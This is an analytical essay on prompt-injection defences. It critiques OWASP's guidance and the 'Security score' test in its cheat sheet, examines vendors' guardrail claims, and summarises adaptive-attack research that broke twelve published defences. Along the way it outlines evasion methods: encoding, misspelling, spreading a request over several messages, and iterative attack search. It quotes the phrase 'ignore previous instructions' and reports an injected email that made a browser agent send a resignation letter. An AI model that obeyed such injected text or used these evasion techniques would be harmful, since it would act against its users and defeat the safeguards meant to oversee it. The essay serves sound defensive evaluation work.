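In its entry on rate limiting, which caps how often somebody can use a model, OWASP states that the measure "slows down attacks rather than preventing them outright" and explains how to estimate the delay. An attack that requires 10,000 interactions takes about 167 hours, or a week, at one interaction per minute. Attackers typically need thousands of queries to fool a model they know nothing about, and about a tenth as many if they know it fully. Prompt injection may take dozens to hundreds of attempts, but attackers can often use ready-made texts. Attackers who practise on a similar model may not have to query the target at all before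 the real attack.

These passages supply two parts of a threat model, the attacker's knowledge and budget. OWASP cites no study for its numbers, which are rough, but a developer can replace them with better ones. OWASP also acknowledges that rate limits do nothing against an injection that succeeds at the first attempt. They protect the email assistant even less, because OWASP prefers limits for each user, account or session. The stranger who sends the email is not a user and has no account or session, so the limit would count the victim's requests instead.

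In its entry on monitoring, OWASP makes the bolder claim that immediate blocking can reduce the impact of an attack to zero if the system detects it with sufficient confidence. This is true but leaves out how many attacks go undetected. OWASP adds that the benefit depends on how accurate the detection is and how well attackers evade it, and that overly aggressive blocking disrupts legitimate use.

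### The cheat sheet and its "Security score"

The *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* contains Python code that programmers can copy into an application. The version described here was stored in July 2026, and OWASP may have revised the cheat sheet since. Citing research on attackers who try many variations of a request, OWASP writes that current defences "only slow attacks", and mentions rate limits, content filters and safety training. It suggests that a robust defence may require a fundamentally different architecture. Its checklist for developers includes understanding these limitations.

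The sample code processes a user's message in four steps:

1. A filter compares the message with four patterns, such as "ignore" followed by "previous instructions", and with six single words: "ignore", "bypass", "override", "reveal", "delete" and "system". If anything matches, the application replies "I cannot process that request."
2. A second check counts risky keywords and sends the message to a human if the total reaches three points.
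3. The application places the message under a heading that marks it as data and tells the model not to follow instructions in it.
4. A last check looks for signs of a leak in the model's answer and replaces a suspicious answer with a refusal.

To test the four steps together, a separate function sends 14 attack strings through them, counts the replies that contain the words "cannot process", and divides the count by 14. A comment in the code labels the result "Security score".

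Tracing the 14 strings through the code by hand shows that the filter stops eight. Seven contain one of the six words, either correctly spelled or scrambled, and the eighth contains one of the four patterns word for word. The test therefore largely checks whether the filter detects the words and patterns already listed in its code.

The other six strings reach the model. They are a plain question about its instructions, a request to act without restrictions, an encoded text, a misspelled one, one with spaces between the letters, and the kind of image link that can send data out. None scores enough points for human review. The test counts a string as blocked only if the model's answer contains "cannot process". OWASP supplies a system prompt that tells the model to use this phrase, but the test function passes an empty one. A model that answers "I can't help with that" therefore fails the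 test. If the last check catches a leak and substitutes its own refusal, that also counts as a failure because the wording is different.

The score can also be too high. An answer that began with "I cannot process that, but" and went on to reveal something confidential would count as a success. An application that answered every message with "I cannot process that request" would score 100%. Several of the strings ask for the system prompt, but if that prompt is empty, it contains nothing confidential to reveal.

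Such an application would be useless, but the test could not detect this because it contains no harmless messages. The filter performs poorly on such messages. To catch scrambled spellings, it looks for any word with the same first and last letters as one of the six words and the same letters between them in any order. Correctly spelled words also meet this condition, so the filter rejects "Please delete the attachment", "The heating system is broken" and any question about bypass surgery. Yet it misses one of the misspelled attacks that OWASP gives as examples elsewhere in the cheat sheet, because the misspelling drops a letter and the filter compares only words of equal length.

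The later steps have similar problems. OWASP recommends human oversight of high-risk operations, but the code decides which requests need review by scoring the words in the user's message. "Send the profit forecast to this address" scores zero. Three of the six keywords that count towards a review are also on the filter's list, so the filter usually rejects messages containing them before a human can see them. The last check would withhold a recipe containing "Instructions: 1." as a suspected leak.

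For the third step, OWASP refers to the research on StruQ. StruQ is a training method, but the sample code only adds headings and a warning to the prompt, so results for StruQ are not evidence that the code works. Nasr and colleagues later broke StruQ as well.

OWASP recommends cleaning external content, but the sample code checks only what the user types and has no step for a fetched email. This is the most important omission for the email assistant.

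A perfect score would mean the application gave an answer containing "cannot process" to each of 14 published strings, sent once each. This models an attacker who has one attempt per string and cannot write a new one. The strings are not a random sample of the attacks the application will face, and even if they were, a perfect score would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 19%. A developer could also raise the score just by adding the missing phrases to the filter.

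The function could still serve as a quick check that a later code change has not disabled the filter. An accurate label for its result would be "share of known test strings refused". "Security score" is an overclaim and contradicts OWASP's warning about persistent attackers in the same cheat sheet.

### How OWASP ranked the risks in 2026

OWASP ordered earlier editions of the Top 10 by practitioners' judgement alone. For the 2026 edition, it also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. According to Wilson, the project built classifiers to read the records, and 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter, because the project's leaders did not want a single noisy year to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

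A vulnerability database normally has one entry for each flaw in a product, whether attackers have exploited it many times or never. Counting entries shows how often people find and publish flaws of a certain kind, which may differ greatly from how often attacks succeed, so calling the entries "incidents" can mislead.

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, and the published weights do not fully explain how it stayed in first place. If OWASP had averaged ranks, prompt injection, which was first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incident records, would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, on which Invicti says the vote and the data fully agree, would have scored about 2 if both ranked it second, and would have come first. OWASP may have averaged scores instead, with prompt injection far ahead in the vote. Or,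 as Invicti suggests, OWASP's explanation for the low incident count may have influenced the result.

OWASP calls this explanation a "defense effect", writing that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but the incident data cannot confirm it because they do not include failed attacks. Invicti goes further, telling readers that low counts "mean the defenses are working". The explanation is also in some tension with Wilson's view, reported by ReversingLabs, that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Both could be true if the defences mainly stop unskilled attackers.

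At least three other explanations would produce the same low count:

| Explanation | Why it is plausible | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Good defence | Many teams invest in filters and better models | Attackers often succeed against undefended decoy assistants and rarely against defended ones |
| Under-reporting | A leaked figure may leave no obvious trace, and a company can repair an online service without telling anyone | Confidential audits find many successful injections that are missing from the public databases |
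| Misclassification | A record may describe the damage and not how the attacker got in | Experts who reread a random sample find injections that the classifiers had sorted under other risks |
| Few attackers | Criminals have easier methods, such as ordinary phishing | Even undefended decoys attract few attempts |

Unprotected decoy assistants would be particularly informative, because attackers would often compromise them if good defence is what prevents successful attacks elsewhere, but rarely if there are few attackers. Researchers would have to make the decoys look like real accounts with something worth stealing.

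*OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese IT site, describes a diagram in the new edition of OWASP's list that arranges the ten risks in three rings. The outer ring contains ways into a system, the middle ring contains weaknesses that amplify an attack, and the centre contains the resulting harm. An email that makes an assistant send out a profit forecast involves all three, because the attack starts as a prompt injection, gains force from excessive agency and ends as a disclosure of sensitive information. A classifier that had to choose one category for this case could reasonably choose any of the three, which is a reason to take misclassification seriously.

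New reporting duties may reduce under-reporting. Constantin reports that since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to notify their national response team of actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. But the law covers products, and a company that gave its own assistant too many permissions may have no product vulnerability to report. The notifications also go to authorities, so they may not appear in the databases that OWASP used.

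Misinformation, where a model's false or misleading output leads a person or another program astray, came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record, the opposite of injection. It finished seventh. OWASP concludes that the incident record understates the risk of injection and that voters understated the risk of misinformation. Each conclusion may be correct, but OWASP could have explained almost any gap between the vote and the data in one of these two ways. Testing these explanations would require evidence from outside the vote and the incident record.

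### Awareness, priorities and certification

OWASP could reply that the Top 10 never promised security. The 2025 edition describes its contents as "for general informational purposes only", and Infosecurity Magazine says such lists are meant to help professionals improve and prioritise their work. This is a good defence of a short introduction, because a developer who has never heard of indirect injection will build a safer assistant after reading one, even if none of its measures comes with a threat model. Specifying an attacker, a budget and a test result for every recommendation would also make the list longer, and fewer people would read it.

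Companies use the lists for more than raising awareness. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* recommends the new edition as "the baseline checklist to test against". CyberSaint reports that security teams use the two Top 10 lists to document AI risk for auditors and boards, and Respan observes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's documents, which have no legal force, as a baseline. OWASP can't prevent all of this use, but it encourages some of it. The 2026 edition has an appendix that maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, which is most useful to people with compliance duties. The AI Exchange's home page advertises the "first and only AI security certification", without explaining whether people or products can obtain it.

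The defence also works better for a list of risks than for a list of countermeasures. A team with one week to work needs to know whether adding a filter or giving the model fewer tools would protect its users better. The 2025 edition gave little help with that choice. The 2026 edition gives more, because it prioritises containment over filtering for a reason that does not depend on the attacker's skill.

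The defence does not excuse the cheat sheet's test function, because a programmer who runs it gets a number that appears to measure security. OWASP could correct this with little work by renaming the result, adding a few dozen ordinary messages and reporting how many the filter blocks, and checking whether each attack reached its goal instead of searching the reply for two words.

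## What vendors claim for their safeguards

A programmer can trace the code behind the cheat sheet's score, but a company choosing a ready-made guardrail often has only a sentence or a number on a web page to judge it by. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell guardrails with their cloud services, Meta offers its own for free, and specialist firms such as Lakera offer guardrails for use with any model.

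The table below quotes eight sentences from vendors' own pages. Microsoft's launch post for Prompt Shields presents a guardrail against both jailbreaks and injections, and a later Microsoft announcement adds Spotlighting to it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) covers filters for harmful text and pictures. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* advertises another guardrail. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) introduces Meta's package of three guardrails for agents, one of which has its own documentation, the *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*. The last two rows come from Lakera's *Advanced Prompt Defense for GenAI Applications* and from Anthropic's post about a browser extension that lets its model Claude act on web pages.

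| Claim | Product and date | Attacker specified | Test described | False positives reported | Limits stated on the same page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reduced indirect prompt injection attack success rates from over 50% to below 2%" | Spotlighting, Microsoft, undated | Someone who hides instructions in documents, emails or websites | "experiments with GPT-family models", with a link to the paper | No | None |
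| "to prevent any jailbreaking of the model" | Prompt Shields, Microsoft, undated | Users, and people who plant text in documents | None | No | None |
| "block up to 88% of harmful multi modal content" | Bedrock Guardrails, AWS, March 2025 | No | None | No | None |
| "identifies and blocks sophisticated prompt injection and jailbreaking techniques" | Model Armor, Google Cloud, undated | No | None | No | None |
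| "a universal jailbreak detector that demonstrates clear state of the art performance" | Prompt Guard 2 in LlamaFirewall, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2025 | Someone who plants text in web pages or emails | None in the abstract, which links to the paper | Not in the abstract | Another of the three guardrails is "still experimental" |
| "can reliably identify and block widely-used injection techniques" | Prompt Guard 2, Meta, undated | Someone who uses known techniques | A private benchmark and a public test for agents | Yes, set at 1% for the main result | Adaptive attacks, unusual applications, some languages |
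| "The world's most advanced prompt defense solution" | Lakera Guard, Lakera, undated | "Anyone", with a list of attack types | A "PINT score" of 97.7%, without explanation | 0.16%, without a data set | None |
| "sets a new standard in robustness to prompt injections" | Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic, undated | An adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment | An internal test with sample sizes | No | "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection" |

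Only Anthropic specifies an attacker budget, and only Meta ties a false positive rate to a test that it describes. Because these are prominent claims rather than a random sample, they cannot show how common any fault is. A short announcement has no room for a full threat model, so an empty cell is not in itself an overclaim. A claim is an overclaim if a buyer who takes it at face value would expect more than the vendor has shown. The claims on these pages do this in four ways: they give an "up to" figure without a denominator, apply a research result to a product, use an absolute verb such as "prevent" or "block", or state a limit only on another page.

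### "Up to 88%"

AWS writes that its filters block "up to 88%" of harmful content, but it doesn't say how many items it tested, where they came from or who judged them harmful. A buyer needs these details to assess the claim. "Up to" means the figure is a maximum, but AWS doesn't say what it is the maximum of. The filters cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, and customers can adjust how strict each one is. If 88% was the result for the best category at the strictest setting, the result for prompt attacks could be far lower.

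By April 2025, AWS was using the same number for a different quantity. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities*, AWS says the product detects harmful content "with up to 88% accuracy". Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions about harmless items. Suppose users upload 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are harmful. A filter that blocks 88% of harmful content stops 88 of those 100, and it may also stop any number of the 900 harmless ones. A filter with 88% accuracy makes 120 mistakes, counting both harmful pictures it lets through and harmless ones it blocks. A filter that let every picture through would make only 100 mistakes, so its accuracy would be 90%.

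AWS demonstrates the filter on two inputs, a diagram showing how to bypass a company's network security and a written request for similar instructions. The guardrail intervened both times with similar confidence scores, which shows that the image and text filters can agree, but two inputs are too few to support a percentage. The product page, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, still lists the 88% figure, along with a 99% figure for Automated Reasoning checks, and AWS does not define either one.

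### From the Spotlighting experiment to the product

Microsoft cites and links to the research behind its Spotlighting figure, so readers can check the claim. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tests three ways of altering a document so that a model can tell the document apart from its own instructions. Delimiting puts marks around the document, datamarking puts a special character between all the words, and encoding converts the whole text into a code, such as base64, that capable models can read.

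The researchers, all at Microsoft, tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and the older model text-davinci-003. They generated 1,000 artificial documents, each containing a variation on one simple attack, which told the model to forget its task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the model abandoned its task completely, so a proper summary that also mentioned the keyword counted as a failed attack. Under a comparable rule, an attack on the email assistant would count as a failure even if the assistant sent out the profit forecast, as long as it also wrote a good summary. Hines and colleagues report that a looser count showed the same trends.

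The following figures are the share of the 1,000 documents whose attack succeeded:

| Defence | Model | Summarising | Answering questions | Effect on ordinary language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50–60% | — | — |
| Datamarking | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3.1% | 8.0% | No loss |
| Datamarking | GPT-4 | — | 1.0% | — |
| Datamarking | text-davinci-003 | 0.0% | 0.0% | — |
| Encoding | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.0% | 1.8% | Large loss |

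Delimiting cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's attack success rate by only about half. Merely telling the model to ignore instructions in the document had almost no effect, which is poor support for the system prompt instruction that OWASP put first in its 2025 list.

Microsoft claims in its announcement that the method cuts the attack success rate "from over 50% to below 2%" while "maintaining task performance". For GPT-3.5-Turbo, which started above 50%, only encoding brought the rate below 2% in both tasks, and encoding made that model much worse at ordinary work. Hines and colleagues advise against using encoding with such models. GPT-4 handled encoded text well in most tasks, but attacks also tended to succeed least often against it without any defence. The reduction in attacks and the maintained performance therefore come from different versions of the method or from different models. The paper's abstract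 had already combined the two results.

The rest of the paper is more careful, especially about attackers who know the method. Hines and colleagues write that defenders "must assume that our entire system prompt has been leaked", in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. They advise against delimiting because an attacker who knows the marks can imitate them. Datamarking with a fixed character fails if the attack contains no spaces, so they recommend choosing new characters and positions for each request. If the mark is five characters drawn at random from a set of 30, an attacker has a one in 24 million chance of guessing it. For encoding, they rule out simple ciphers because an attacker could write text that the cipher turns into plain instructions. They suggest base64 instead.

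Hines and colleagues did not test any of these attackers. The odds of guessing a mark also apply only to forgery. An attacker who cannot imitate the marks can still look for a text that the model obeys even when it is marked, and an experiment with one kind of attack is weak evidence of how often that would work. Hines and colleagues recognised a related problem in another experiment, where putting examples of attacks in the system prompt reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's attack success rate to below 5%. They distrusted this result because the examples were too similar to the test attacks. They expected Spotlighting to generalise better because, in their view, it addresses the structure of the problem, but they admitted that they did not clearly understand why it helps.

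"Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting" compares Spotlighting to old telephone networks, which sent control tones and voices down the same line at different frequencies. This stopped accidental interference, but hobbyists learned to imitate the tones and made free long-distance calls. According to the paper, Spotlighting likewise "is not perfectly secure against interference". The telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, which current language models do not have.

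*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a later paper by Google researchers, describes a variant of the method that inserts a special token after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. It attributes most of the benefit to the way these tokens break up the words that trigger an attack, and predicts that the defence would work poorly in some languages. If the same is true of Microsoft's versions, they work more by obscuring the phrases that usually mislead the model than by teaching it where a text came from. An attacker might then succeed with other phrases.

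The product also differs from what Hines and colleagues tested. In the announcement's sample code, an application sends a document to Microsoft's service and receives a finding that labels one sentence as a high-risk injection. Microsoft tells developers they can "[b]lock unsafe content before it reaches the model". In the experiment, every document reached the model in altered form, with no detector and no blocking, so the 2% is not a detector's error rate.

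The technical documentation, Microsoft's *Prompt shields content filtering*, describes a method closer to the one in the paper. The service converts documents to base64 and tells the model to trust them less. Customers have to switch this on, and it uses more tokens, which can raise costs or push a long document over the size limit. A customer who enables Prompt Shields and reads only the announcement might believe that Spotlighting is already working. Even with the setting on, a rate measured on models from 2023 or earlier does not predict how a newer model will perform. The newer model may resist more attacks by itself and may read base64 more reliably, but attackers will also have had years to practise.

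Meta's figures for LlamaFirewall also appear in other people's guidance. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) explains how to connect the package to OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, and repeats the result that the three guardrails together cut the attack success rate by 90%, from 17.6% to 1.75%. The figures come from AgentDojo, a public test in which agents handle jobs such as email and banking while some tool results contain injected instructions. Vaughan also reports a drawback of the kind vendors often omit, which is that the agent's score for useful work fell by about a tenth, from 47.7% to 42.7%. But a programmer who connects the guardrails to a coding tool will have a different model, tools and incoming text, so the results may not carry over.

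### "Prevent", "block" and "stop"

In its launch post for Prompt Shields, Microsoft says the insurer AXA uses the product "to prevent any jailbreaking of the model". The wording is Microsoft's, but it follows a quotation from an AXA manager and could be mistaken for his opinion. He speaks only of giving employees AI tools in a secure and reliable environment in less than three months.

Read strictly, the sentence states a purpose. A company can install a lock to prevent any burglary without claiming that no burglar will ever get in. But the post gives no test, rate or limit that would lead a buyer to read the sentence that way, so many will take it as a guarantee.

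Elsewhere in the post, Microsoft gives an imagined example in which a platform for writing marketing copy uses Prompt Shields to ensure that "all AI-generated content is safe, ethical, and compliant". No guardrail could ensure this. The example also confuses blocking prompt attacks with filtering harmful content. In it, Prompt Shields blocks requests for hate speech, but the documentation defines a prompt attack as an attempt to get around the system's rules. A plain request for hate speech is not such an attempt, so an ordinary content filter would have to catch it.

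Google's claim that Model Armor "identifies and blocks" sophisticated techniques is harder to refute because it includes no figure. It would be true if the product blocked a few such techniques some of the time, but a buyer will probably take it to mean nearly all of them. Lakera's heading "How Lakera stops the attacks" uses the verb that David C told readers to be wary of.

Meta claims in its model card that Prompt Guard 2 can "identify and block widely-used injection techniques", and gives a variant of "ignore previous instructions" as an example. The verb "block" need not be a problem here, because the claim covers only a known class of attacks and a test could support it.

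Lakera publishes two different false positive rates. The page in the table gives 0.16%, while Lakera's *The leading security platform to secure your AI future* gives 0.01% "in production" and advertises more than a million transactions per application per day. If nearly all of a million daily messages were harmless, the first rate would mean about 1,600 wrongly blocked messages a day and the second about 100. Both rates could be correct for different customers or periods, but a buyer cannot tell because Lakera does not say on either page how it determined which blocked messages were harmless. Lakera is unusually well placed to publish an informative test because it draws on attacks from Gandalf, a public game with more than a million players.

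### Limits that appear on another page

Google describes Model Armor's limits in its documentation but not on the product page. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the service judges each prompt and response without considering earlier messages, so an attacker may escape detection by spreading a request over several innocent-looking messages. The service also doesn't decode text in base64 or similar encodings, although encoding is a well-known trick and OWASP includes an example in its 14 test strings. It doesn't check images embedded in files, and it scans only the first 256 web addresses in a text.

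The documentation also makes clear that "blocks" depends on the customer's settings. In one mode, Model Armor only records what it finds. In the other, it returns a verdict, and the application or service that called it has to do the blocking. Customers choose how confident the filter must be before it reports a violation:

| Setting | What the filter flags | Risk of false positives, in Google's words |
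|---|---|---|
| High | Only near-certain violations | "Very low" |
| Medium and above | Violations with medium or high likelihood | "Moderate" |
| Low and above | Anything with a slight indication of a violation | "High" |

Google Cloud suggests starting with the medium setting for injections and jailbreaks, and with the high setting for applications such as Gemini Enterprise, to avoid false positives. At the high setting, the filter acts only when it is nearly certain, which is hard to reconcile with blocking sophisticated attacks. The documentation gives no detection or false positive rate for any setting, but Google sensibly advises customers to measure missed attacks and false positives on their own messages before they turn blocking on.

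Meta also puts the claim and the warning in separate documents. Its developer page, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, says that the classifiers "detect prompt injection and jailbreaking attacks" and refers readers to the model card for details. The warning that attackers may develop methods specifically to get past the classifier appears only in the card.

The card also defines "prompt injection" much more narrowly. Prompt Guard 2 labels a text as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first version had a separate label for text that only contained out-of-place instructions, such as a request on a web page to recommend one product above all others. Meta dropped this label because it found the objective "too broad to be useful". The email from a harried colleague that succeeded in the LLMail-Inject contest would probably count as harmless under the new definition.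 A developer who wants to protect an email assistant needs to know this, but the word "detect" does not make it clear.

Meta's two model cards also show how much a detection rate depends on the test. *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024) reports that the first version caught 99.5% of injections similar to its training data, with 0.8% false positives. It caught 71.4% of a separate collection of difficult indirect injections, with 1.0% false positives, and 97.5% of unfamiliar jailbreaks, with 3.9% false positives. When Meta retested this version for the second card, using another collection of jailbreaks and a limit of 1% false positives, it caught only 21.2%. Its successor caught 97.5% in the same test. A buyer who had seen only the first version's earlier 97.5% score would have greatly overestimated how many jailbreaks it catches when it must rarely flag harmless messages.

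A short page about a safeguard can leave out detail, but its wording should not conflict with the longer document. Meta's introduction to LlamaFirewall, for example, calls the package "purpose-built for production environments". The abstract confirms that Meta uses it in production, but also describes the guardrail that checks an agent's reasoning as "still experimental". A reader of the introduction alone would not know to rely less on that guardrail.

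### Vendors that call the problem unsolved

The same companies acknowledge the limits of safeguards on other pages. Microsoft's guidance on indirect injection tells developers to expect some successful attacks and warns that no single solution is sufficient. Meta's *Llama Protections* states that there is "no one-size-fits-all guardrail detection to prevent all risks". In its guidance on securing agents, AWS says Bedrock Guardrails can be "a highly effective preventative control" against injection, but that systems "should not rely on these defenses alone". It advises customers to test each release with both attacks and harmless requests, and to record detection rates and false positives.

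Pages that give such advice sometimes still overstate security elsewhere. Microsoft lists among the benefits of its layered approach that systems "remain functional and safe even under adversarial conditions", which no developer who expects successful attacks could promise.

In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". The company had trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas web browser. The model could try each injection in a simulator and revise it before the final attempt. One of its injections, placed in an email, made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI published this example with advice to users,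 such as staying logged out of websites where possible and avoiding vague requests like "take whatever action is needed".

But OpenAI gave no success rate from before or after the update that followed, so readers cannot tell how large the danger is. The company also compared prompt injection to online scams. The Decoder, a news site about AI, objected that users can learn to recognise scams, whereas only OpenAI can find a technical remedy for its agent, and that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users. The advice to users partly supports this objection, although OpenAI also describes a good deal of its own work.

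Anthropic tested its browser extension against an attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work, with 100 attempts per environment. With Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of the attacks succeeded. The safeguards from the extension's original launch reduced this only to 7.6%, and the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%, with roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts behind each figure. Anthropic published the 7.6% figure even though it shows that the earlier safeguards did little for this model. It adds that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk" and that the problem is far from solved. It does not report how often the safeguards interfere with harmless pages. Its later models do better, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios with Claude Opus 5.

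Outsiders sometimes state a product's limits more plainly than its seller does. *Azure Prompt Shields Guardrail Usage*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation for a library that connects applications to guardrails, warns that hosted injection detectors have "known evasion gaps under adaptive attacks". It tells developers to treat Prompt Shields as one layer of defence and "not a complete mitigation". Microsoft's launch post does not include this warning. HiddenLayer, a security company that sells competing guardrails, writes that the protections trained into closed models help against older attacks but "crumble" when sophisticated attackers develop new or adaptive ones. Buyers can fairly ask any guardrail seller, including HiddenLayer, for results from testing its own product against such attacks.

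A general admission such as "no solution is perfect" is of limited use for choosing a product, because it is equally true of a filter that misses 1% of attacks and one that misses 60%. Specific limits are more useful. For example, developers who know that Model Armor does not decode base64 can decode such text themselves before sending it for screening.

### Do customers need simplicity, and do details help attackers?

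Vendors could reply that customers need simple statements, since a manager comparing ten products may spend only a minute on each page, and the engineers who install the product will read the documentation anyway. They could add that a company that lists every condition may lose the sale to a competitor that makes bolder claims. These arguments have some merit, particularly the one about competition.

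Simple statements can still be accurate, such as "No browser agent is immune to prompt injection." Microsoft could have written about Spotlighting, "In a 2024 test with an older model and one simple kind of attack, an early version cut the attack's success rate from over 50% to below 2%." A manager who read that would know to ask for a newer test. The division of labour between managers and engineers also works badly if the manager decides, based on the product page, to give the email assistant access to the whole company's mail.

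Vendors are also likely to reply that details help attackers, and some details do. Meta acknowledged in its first model card that releasing the classifier openly allows attackers to construct inputs that mislead it. OpenAI does not show outsiders its agent's full reasoning, and says that access to this reasoning gives its own automated attacker an advantage over external ones. This secrecy is reasonable because it may help OpenAI find weaknesses first, but the company would be unwise to assume that others cannot find them without seeing the reasoning.

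Meta nevertheless judged its open classifier worth using, because less motivated attackers tend to use common techniques that it catches easily, and more motivated ones have to get past both the classifier and the model. According to Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall*, Sahana Chennabasappa, one of LlamaFirewall's developers, also argues that safety systems built into closed models lack the transparency and auditability that complex applications require. Meta has an interest in this argument, because openness distinguishes its product from its rivals', but a customer who cannot inspect a guardrail does have to rely on the vendor's word.

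Most of the information missing from the table would not help an attacker much. An attacker cannot learn which words a filter looks for from its false positive rate, the number of attempts in a test or the age of the model. Anthropic published its success rates without publishing the attacks. Knowing that Model Armor does not decode base64 could save an attacker some time, but Google already publishes that fact in its documentation, so secrecy cannot be the reason for leaving it off the product page.

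## What adaptive attacks found

Most success rates that vendors publish come from static tests, which run a fixed set of attacks against a product. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimises the attack against the particular defence. The attacker usually proposes a text, tests it on the defended system, scores the result and revises the text, repeating these steps until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

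An attacker targeting the email assistant might build a copy of it with the same filter and send the copy an email. If the filter blocks the email, the attacker changes whatever seems to have triggered it. If the email gets through but the assistant ignores it, the attacker keeps the wording that passed the filter and changes the rest. A person, a program or another language model can make the revisions.

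### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers learned the importance of adaptive attacks from work on programs that recognise images. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that people barely notice, but in a way that makes the program mislabel it. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting such pictures and got past all ten. A year later, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that many defences worked only by disrupting the calculation that standard attacks use to find the right changes. The harmful changes still existed and could be found with a different calculation. By 2020, many researchers who proposed defences were running adaptive attacks of their own, but Florian Tramèr and colleagues still broke 13 of these defences with better attacks.

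According to Nasr and colleagues, training an image classifier on a fixed collection of attacks did not make it robust. Training helped when researchers optimised new attacks against the classifier throughout training, but only against the kinds of attack they used. Nasr and colleagues also note that simple automatic methods break image defences better than people can, whereas skilled people often outdo automatic methods against language models. A thorough test of a language model defence therefore needs both automatic and human attacks.

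### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

Carlini and Tramèr also worked with Nasr and others on *The Attacker Moves Second*, which came out in October 2025 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The team, mostly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, took 12 published defences and chose the attacks that seemed most likely to break each one.

| Kind of attack | How the attacker revises | What the attacker sees | Scale |
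|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | GCG calculates which tokens to swap | The model's internals | In the standard method, 500 steps with 512 queries each |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model writes attacks, and training rewards the better ones | Outputs and numerical scores | 32 sessions of five attempts for each case |
| Search | A language model rewrites promising earlier attempts | Outputs and, for filters, the verdict and confidence score | Up to 800 attempts per scenario |
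| Human | Contestants rewrite their texts by hand | The agent's reasoning and tool calls as they happen | Over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes |

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much computing power it takes to break. For most of the injection defences, they used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the public test for agents that Meta also used for LlamaFirewall. For jailbreaks, they used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

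The table shows their main results as attack success rates, with a range where the fixed attacks gave different results on different models. A dash in the last column means that none of the guidance described in earlier sections recommends the measure. Elsewhere, a dash means that their discussion of the defence gives only the adaptive result.

| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Guidance that recommends it |
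|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Microsoft, as an option in Prompt Shields; OWASP advises labelling external content |
| Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% | Learn Prompting, through a link in Salesforce's documentation |
| RPO (an optimised system prompt) | — | 96–98% | — |
| Circuit Breakers (training against jailbreaks) | — | 100% | — |
| StruQ | Near zero | 100% | OWASP's cheat sheet refers to the research |
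| MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% | — |
| Protect AI's detector | 0–31% | 90% | Protect AI; OWASP advises filters in general |
| PromptGuard | 0–35% | 94% | Meta; Vaughan's guide to Codex CLI |
| PIGuard | 0–1% | 71% | OWASP advises filters in general |
| Model Armor | 0–33% | 90% | Google Cloud |
| DataSentinel | Near zero | Bypassed in every case | — |
| MELON | 0–23% | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence | — |

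The adaptive results for the four filters are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and those for MELON are for Llama 3.3 70B. MELON compares two runs of the agent. The 76% came from a search that used no information about this comparison. Once the attacker knew how the second run worked, the search found texts that had different effects in the two runs.

Some of the recommended measures looked weak even before the adaptive attacks. The 1% quoted for the two prompt defences comes from testing Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a fixed attack succeeded in 30% of scenarios with no defence, 28% with Spotlighting and 21% with Prompt Sandwiching. A developer who had run this simple test would not have expected much from either defence. MetaSecAlign is a better example of a defence that performs well against a fixed attack but fails against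 adaptive ones.

GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack than the other models. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence, 56% with Model Armor and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would raise these rates, but they did not test this.

The human contestants did best. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the contestants together succeeded in all of them, and the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred worked on a scenario and the search ran only once. The best contestant among those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

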